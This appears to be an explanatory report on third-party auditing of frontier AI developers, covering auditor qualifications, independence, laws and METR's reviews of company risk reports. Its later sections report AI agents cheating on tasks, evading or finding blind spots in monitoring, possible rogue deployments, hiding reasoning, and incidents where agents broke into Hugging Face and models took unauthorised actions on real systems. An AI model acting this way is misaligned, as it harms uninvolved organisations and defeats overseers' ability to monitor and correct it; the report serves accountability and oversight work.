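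Brundage and colleagues propose a cheaper safeguard, in which companies would promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditor's test questions without the auditor's consent. The auditor would also plant distinctive pieces of text among the questions. If a later model can complete that text, a company has probably broken its promise.

### Repeating the company's tests

Companies test their own models extensively, and an auditor can check that work in several ways instead of designing every test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, starts with replication, in which outsiders rerun a test with the same questions and scoring. Replication can uncover mistakes in the original run or show that a small change of wording changes the result.

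Repeating every test is expensive, so the auditor has to choose which ones to repeat. If five of a company's 100 internal tests are misleading and she repeats 20 at random, she has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. Random choice makes it hard for the company to prepare, which is one reason the colleges in Gujarat used it. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors more often repeat tests with surprising or critical results, such as a score just below the level at which the company would have to add safeguards. A sensible auditor would choose some tests at random and others for their results.

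Replicating a company's test result doesn't show that the test is valid. If a company assesses biological weapons risk with a microbiology quiz, an auditor who gets the same score may learn only that the model knows microbiology. The auditor also has to check whether the test measures the dangerous ability and whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. For example, a model that fails to design a weapon alone might still help a trained biologist do it.

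The Frontier Model Forum warns that exact replication may be impossible when a test depends on trade secrets or on equipment that a company can't safely share. That may well be true, but the companies decide when those conditions apply. In such cases, an auditor could watch the company run the test, which would provide weaker evidence than running it herself but better evidence than reading about it.

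### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

An audit doesn't help the public if the company releases a different model from the one that was audited. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. The carmaker's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect official emissions tests, and turned the pollution controls down at other times. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it runs the model itself and usually knows when an evaluator is using it. It could send the evaluator's questions to a better-behaved version.

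As a first step, they suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which the company would show to evaluators and users. This reveals nothing about the model's design, but it works only if the company reports the numbers honestly. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to compare statistical signatures as well. For example, an auditor could send the audited model and the public one the same question 1,000 times each, from an account that the company can't recognise. If the audited model answers "yes" 48% of the time and the public one 62%, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the company would need to explain it.

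A match is less conclusive, because two models may agree on these questions but differ on others. At AAL-4, special hardware and encrypted records would show which model was running, so the auditor wouldn't have to infer it from the answers.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors pre-register their work, as many scientists do, by writing down the questions, measures and pass mark before seeing any results. Suppose a company has said that it will add safeguards if a model completes "about a third" of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 36%. Without a pass mark set in advance, whoever interprets "about a third" can decide whether the safeguards are required.

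A fixed plan could also stop an auditor from following up something unexpected. If an employee mentions in an interview that engineers often switch off a filter to save money, the auditor should look into it even if the plan didn't cover filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom. It is compatible with a fixed plan if the report states which findings came from planned tests and which from later investigation, since unplanned findings are more likely to be flukes.

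### When findings expire

An accurate finding can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to lapse or lose its status when one of them changes materially. How often an auditor reviews each part of the company's work would depend on how quickly that part changes. The auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year and examine each major release as it happens, while software monitors the public systems continuously.

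There is no agreement yet on which changes to a system should void an audit. If every new instruction to a chatbot does, a company that adjusts its chatbot weekly would need a new audit every week. But if only a new model does, the audit would remain valid even after the company connects the old model to web search.

### When a company refuses access

A company may refuse to show an auditor something she has asked for. If the report then says only that she found no problems, the company gains by hiding its worst records. Brundage and colleagues want the report to list what the auditor could not examine and why. When the company has no adequate reason for refusing, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning she treats the refusal as evidence against the company. An arbitrator would settle disputes about whether a reason was adequate.

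They cite financial auditing standards as a model, but those standards are milder. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or declines to give one. She gives an adverse opinion only when she has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong.

A company's refusal to give an auditor records is stronger evidence that it is hiding something when honest companies rarely refuse. If one company in five has something to hide in the records, and 90% of those companies refuse along with 10% of the others, who fear a leak, the chance that a refusing company is hiding something is about 69%. If the auditor offers to read the records in a guarded room at the company, and only 2% of the honest companies still refuse while the 90% figure stays the same, the chance rises to about 92%.

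## Qualifications and independence of frontier auditors

Access to a company's records is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret them or who would lose too much by reporting what they show. Gujarat's pollution auditors had suitable degrees but still invented readings. There is no agreement on which degrees qualify someone to audit frontier AI, and many of the people who understand the models have worked for the companies that build them.

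### What an auditor needs to know

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators with significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Its examples of a suitable background for evaluation team members include a PhD in a relevant field and three years of applied work. A company can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example by advertising for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

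These are qualifications for testing a model, which is only part of an audit. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that the Code requires companies to give external evaluators free access, but that the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of how companies run their own evaluations.

The 2025 international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use or development of AI. The certifying firm's auditors need to understand AI and know how to check, for example, whether a company has made someone responsible for each risk and corrects the problems it finds. They don't need to be able to bring out an ability that a model's safety training has hidden. A certificate confirms only that the company's management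 system meets ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company could still have a dangerous model.

No single certificate could cover everything a frontier audit involves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An auditor has to know how people break into computers to find out whether a thief could copy a model's weights. A biologist is better placed to judge whether a test of weapons knowledge measures anything dangerous, and a machine-learning researcher to judge whether the model recognised the test. A conventional auditor is suited to checking whether the board saw the result before the release.

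Suppose serious faults are equally common in four fields, and a specialist finds 90% of those in her own field and 20% of those in the other three. Alone, she would find about 38% of all the faults, while a team with one specialist per field would find 90%. An exam also goes out of date quickly when a field's methods change every few months.

The usual solution is a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and brings in specialists for the parts she can't judge. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting, or consortia of several organisations. Brundage told Kahn that a "dream team" might combine people from an audit firm, a computer security testing company and an AI safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic.

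Illinois has adopted similar requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). An audit firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The firm's report must list everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Teams can still miss faults that take knowledge of two fields to recognize. A security specialist may discover that any engineer can switch off a certain filter, and consider it a minor lapse. The biologist on the team knows that this filter is all that stops the model from explaining how to grow a virus, but nobody has told her that engineers can switch it off. The lead auditor has to make the connection, so she needs interactional expertise, in Collins and Evans's sense, in all four fields, which no standard exam tests.

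### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading evaluation organisations working in the public interest. SecureBio, a member that tests models for abilities someone could misuse in biology, helped write the standard and has published how it applies each of the five parts:

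1. **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the company will release, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training as well. It discloses which versions it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, its public report includes that judgement.
2. **Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other projects, and it discloses which arrangement applied. Payment never depends on the results, and no AI developer may control its work.
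3. **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own report. The developer can read the report before publication to point out confidential business information.
4. **Transparent methods and results.** The report describes the tests, tools, settings and results, how long SecureBio had access, and how any shortage of access or time probably affected its judgement.
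5. **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and protected intellectual property. Developers may not remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also discloses whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

The first part requires an evaluator to ask for good access and to be honest about what it got, but not to turn down a job when the access is poor. An evaluator who had three days with a heavily filtered model could comply, as long as the report made this clear. The second part, as SecureBio describes it, doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer.

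SecureBio has added its own rules. It keeps a secret set of test questions, called a holdout set, and compares models' scores on it with their scores on questions it has shared. If a model gets 80 of 100 shared questions right but only 60 of 100 equally difficult secret ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 times, so the model has probably seen some of the shared questions in training. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

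The evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves, and SecureBio mentions no outside body that checks whether members follow it. Because the rules are public, readers can still easily spot some breaches, such as a report that doesn't disclose who paid for the work. They would not be able to see others, such as leaving out an embarrassing result at a developer's request.

### Shares, jobs and dependence on one client

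*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways an assessor can lose independence without committing fraud. People who leave an AI company often still own shares that they can't sell for some time. If they become assessors, a damaging report on their old employer could cost them money. Shares can also bias an assessor towards harshness, because someone who owns part of one company may gain from a damaging report on its competitor.

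The Illinois law forbids a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The ban clearly applies to an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, but less clearly to one whose employees own shares, since a separate clause only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among the staff.

Past or prospective employment at the audited company creates a similar problem. An auditor who hopes to work for the company may go easy on it, and one who has just left it may be reluctant to criticise decisions they helped make. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods in both directions. California considered such periods but chose a weaker rule. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which tracks the state's bill on AI auditors, an earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited or auditing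 a former employer. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

An auditor may also depend on one client for too much of its income. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company pays more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. In the UK, a firm must give up a listed client that will regularly pay more than 10%. If all its clients paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. There are hardly that many frontier AI companies, so a firm that audited only them would exceed these limits. If a client paid $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, the firm would need about $5.7 million in other income to keep that client's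 share within 15%.

Fee limits also don't prevent every conflict. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which also paid it for consulting. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, so neither limit would have applied. The Houston partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. A limit would have to apply to each office's or partner's income to catch this dependence.

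Independence also depends on whether the company's staff feel free to talk to auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, auditors will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

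### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

One objection to strict independence rules is that they would leave almost nobody to do the audits. Kahn points out that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often tempt them away with lucrative offers.

How much an independence rule shrinks the pool of qualified auditors depends on how it is written. Suppose 100 people can lead the technical side of an audit, and 60 of them used to work at one of five frontier companies, 12 at each. A ban on all former employees leaves 40 people. A rule that nobody may audit a former employer leaves 88 for each company. If that restriction ends two years after a person leaves, and half of each company's former employees left more than two years ago, 94 are available for each company.

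The narrower rules still allow some conflicts. A former employee of one company may have friends at all five or share the industry's assumptions about which risks matter. But a team can include people from outside the industry to challenge those assumptions, and it can apply the strictest rules to the lead auditor, who signs the conclusions. A specialist who answers one narrow question about computer chips has less opportunity to distort the result.

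The case for being strict about who selects and pays the auditor is stronger, because changing this excludes no one. Reforms that included this change made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The new American laws mostly do not address how auditors are selected and paid.

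### The laws and the White House accord

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires them.

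| | Who must have an audit or evaluation | Who carries it out | How they qualify | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A third party that the company chooses and pays | Demonstrated competence; experience with frontier safety experts; no financial interest | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, if later |
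| California SB 813 | Nobody | Independent verification organisations, if a company wants one | State approval based on expertise, methods and independence | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only, for audits the law covers | Registration, a fee and rules on independence | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit required | No audit required | The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
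| White House accord | Nobody, but six companies have signed | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Must be independent and external | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Independent external evaluators | Expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, information security | Duties under the AI Act began in August 2025 |

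The Illinois audit checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires each company to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous. A company that set its thresholds too high but followed its plan could therefore get a good report.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the harm would not meet the definition, no matter how many died.

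Auditors in Illinois will have a right to all material reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but the company can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law is weaker than AEF-1 on who controls redactions. SecureBio decides what to withhold from its own reports, while in Illinois the company makes the redactions, which must be necessary for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. The company has to send state officials only the redacted copy.

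California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will approve "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The state can develop grounds for suspending them, including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

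AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, an unregistered group could still test whether a model can help make a weapon, as long as it wasn't checking legal compliance. The official summary of AB 1405 mentions no exam. The bill exempts licensed accountants from some of the reporting and independence rules under certain conditions, since they already answer to the state's accountancy board. That board knows a lot about conflicts of interest, but an accountant's licence doesn't show skill with AI models.

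The White House accord is one page long and voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNBC, it makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would use independent verification organisations at the federal level. Illinois would let companies follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits were at least roughly as strict.

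### The size and funding of the sector

The organisations that would do this work are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, while the companies it evaluates employ thousands. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Large firms are also entering the field, including Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty will place staff inside Anthropic.

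METR's funding has grown quickly. In November 2025, it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the following year, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years. If they did so over three, METR would receive about $24 million a year from these commitments.

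Much less money goes to work on the rules for audits. AVERI, the think tank that Brundage founded in January 2026, had raised $7.5 million when it launched, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff over two years. AVERI doesn't carry out audits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it has argued for making them compulsory and endorsed the Illinois bill. Kahn reports that its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, below executive level, and an insurer that specialises in AI. These donors may have an interest in what AVERI recommends, even though it takes no fees from companies.

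METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked the evaluator's reports couldn't cut off METR's income, but it could offer its next model to a different evaluator.

Small organisations may also struggle to protect what companies show them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Frontier companies attract spies and thieves, who may find it easier to get in through an evaluator that has 50 staff and access to several of these companies.

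Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC he worries that under the current arrangement, an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may lose business.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the biggest companies. The larger sum would pay for up to 50 audits at AAL-2.

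An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as a record of finding faults in models and good security. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

Like the Gujarat reform, the fund would stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors, but it would not by itself add surprise checks on the auditors' work. Its main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. If one company objected to a report and stopped paying, the others would have to cover its share or leave that company unassessed. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money, but its members are the companies that the fund would assess. A compulsory levy would solve both problems but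 would require legislation.

### Who would audit the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, a non-profit body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and bad auditors could lose their accreditation. They also propose several levels of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a single certificate would not have to cover everything.

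The PCAOB's record shows that such inspections are useful but guarantee little. In 2023, two decades after the inspections began, its inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits examined. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Readers of the deficient audits' reports would not have known that evidence was missing.

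The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits, but an AI equivalent could inspect all of them if only ten companies needed an audit each year. It would have to recruit its inspectors from the same small group of people as the auditors, however, because both jobs require the same rare skills.

California's register is a more modest step. The state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, but they will rarely know that an auditor skipped a test at a company. New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools had the same weakness.

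Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that the government license verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act and has given money to AVERI. OpenAI supports the act's provision on verification organisations. The few groups with relevant knowledge are, unsurprisingly, writing the rules together, which is another reason to have someone outside those groups inspect the auditors' work.

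### Do evaluators lend companies legitimacy?

Some critics who fear that AI could wipe out humanity think that outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if somebody must act on a bad result, and that evaluators attract money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for laws that require such action. They also say that outside evaluation leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. Meanwhile, the company can tell the public that independent experts have tested its model.

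A test can mislead people who read more into it than it can support. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test that misses half of such abilities finds nothing. Their estimate should fall to about 11%. If they see "independently tested" and lower it to 2%, the evaluator has left them worse informed than before, even though every sentence in the report is true. To address this, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose poor access, but a company's press release may leave that out.

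Defenders of evaluators reply that laws need people who can carry them out. Legislators can more easily require audits when auditors and methods already exist, and Illinois now requires them. This weakens the claim that evaluations only distract from regulation. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because the Illinois law makes a company publish its audit findings but doesn't bar it from releasing a model the auditor considers dangerous.

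The critics also say that evaluators are too close to the companies, which control access and have employed many of the evaluators' staff. Defenders compare this with financial regulators, who often hire from banks because few other people understand banking. That is a fair defence of hiring former employees, but it doesn't address the companies' control over access, because most AI companies can still choose a different evaluator after a bad report, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

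Laws can also lend legitimacy. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts in injury lawsuits to presume that a company had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. California dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it, and the state must announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

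## External audits of frontier companies carried out so far

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so what people know about examining frontier companies comes from outsiders the companies invited. METR has done much of this work, though it didn't call it auditing at first. After testing early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it asked people not to say it had audited either model and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations.

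The tests fell short of an audit in several ways. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR couldn't fine-tune GPT-4. It also never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and solve some problems better, so any verdict it gave would have been about a different version.

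### A review of Anthropic's sabotage report

By 2025 METR was reviewing a company's confidential argument that its models were safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rates the risk as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined, including a model undermining safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, and copying itself out of the company.

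A small METR team worked on the review from 20 August to 28 October 2025 and, as usual, took no payment. Anthropic gave it the full report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test.

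Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's chain of thought. This mattered because developers read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised for writing such things down may learn to leave them out without behaving any better. METR hadn't found a mistake in the files, but it knew the safety argument depended on this answer, so it pressed for details. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

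METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is weak evidence, because if one in ten of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the answers, it would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, while ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

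METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version raised 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without putting it into words, and that Anthropic underestimated how much the model's ability to recognize tests could distort the results. It also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how complicated some kinds of sabotage would have to be. These doubts didn't change METR's conclusion, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had caused no such trouble. Those reasons become less reassuring as models become more capable.

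METR had to take some things on trust. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though the estimate mattered to its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked all of them.

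### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

METR next reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March 2026 it again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it had noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

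METR's review in May was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, meaning AI systems that do the work of human researchers in some field. Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it replaced the researchers.

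Survey size matters a lot here. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, as many as 14% of the staff might still think it could (at the usual 95% confidence). Those employees might be the ones who had found the best way to use it.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted the section's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR took them into account in an updated review, but still did not think the argument adequately supported the conclusion. METR published both reviews and advised people to read the original, so anyone can see what Anthropic changed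 after the criticism.

In both spring reviews, METR relied on the fact that nothing terrible had happened since the model's release. That is fair evidence about a model already in use, but nobody deciding whether to release the next model will have such evidence about it.

### Four companies in one month

A review of one company's report can't show whether its competitors are more careless. In its November 2025 progress report, METR said it planned to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a picture of the industry. It piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents that a company uses internally start running without its permission or oversight. These agents are often newer than anything the public can use,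 so tests of released products would miss them.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary of METR's study, reports as the main finding that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misbehaviour. When agents succeeded at hard tasks, they had cheated 16% of the time, so an evaluator who counted 50 successes should have counted about 42.

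The companies' monitoring software caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. An agent that needed five suspicious actions to go unnoticed would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts if each had an independent 20% chance of escaping notice, but it could succeed more often if it found one blind spot that it could use every time. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for blind spots by attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

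METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. They found new vulnerabilities there too. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. OpenAI got a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not say where it had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

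METR's study of four companies left out the indirect ways in which AI could undermine human control, which might be slow and spread across many companies. Brundage and colleagues leave comparable effects out of audits altogether.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The task for outsiders was different this time, because the harm had already happened and they had to find out why the agents had done it.

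On 28 July, METR published a list of the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need and ways to share the results. METR's own investigation appeared on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood.

METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and the messages and files they had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. From what the agents wrote and did, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Guarding the answers better would therefore do little to stop agents from breaking into another company's systems to learn how they are being scored.

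Learning this required the record of the intruder's reasoning, which only the developer had, because Hugging Face could see only what the intruder touched. Even that record may be incomplete, because a model can pursue a goal without writing it down, as METR pointed out in 2025. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could also cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

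The investigation covered one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even roughly right, outsiders have studied only a small share of the incidents.

### Tests that reached real systems

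OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In several other cases, the test came from the outside evaluator.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

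The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So even a government body very experienced in testing models could not be sure that a model would stay within a test's limits.

The people at risk in these incidents had no part in the tests. Switching off a model's safeguards to see what it can do may harm such people, so an evaluator has to know how to contain a test as well as how to score it. None of the five parts of AEF-1, as SecureBio describes them, covers containment.

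Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of tests that had also been online. It noticed these tests in August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

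The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time. The four were also similar, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose clean record in public use had reassured METR in March. METR's statement was accurate, since the incident happened in a test before the release. A reviewer would have wanted this kind of evidence, but Anthropic didn't know it existed. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

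Companies also have an interest in how people explain such events. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, says the company later backed away from this letter. Anthropic now blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

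### Two chapters of one risk report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026, and METR reviewed two of its chapters on very different terms.

The first review, published on 20 October, concerned the danger that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers questioned the method but agreed, as METR had in May, that the risk was low.

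METR had far more information for its second review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Faster progress would give everybody else less time to notice and fix problems, a remote effect that no user of Claude could observe.

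Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of a common index of benchmark scores. METR's overall estimate was that progress was about twice as fast, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index may overstate the speedup because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

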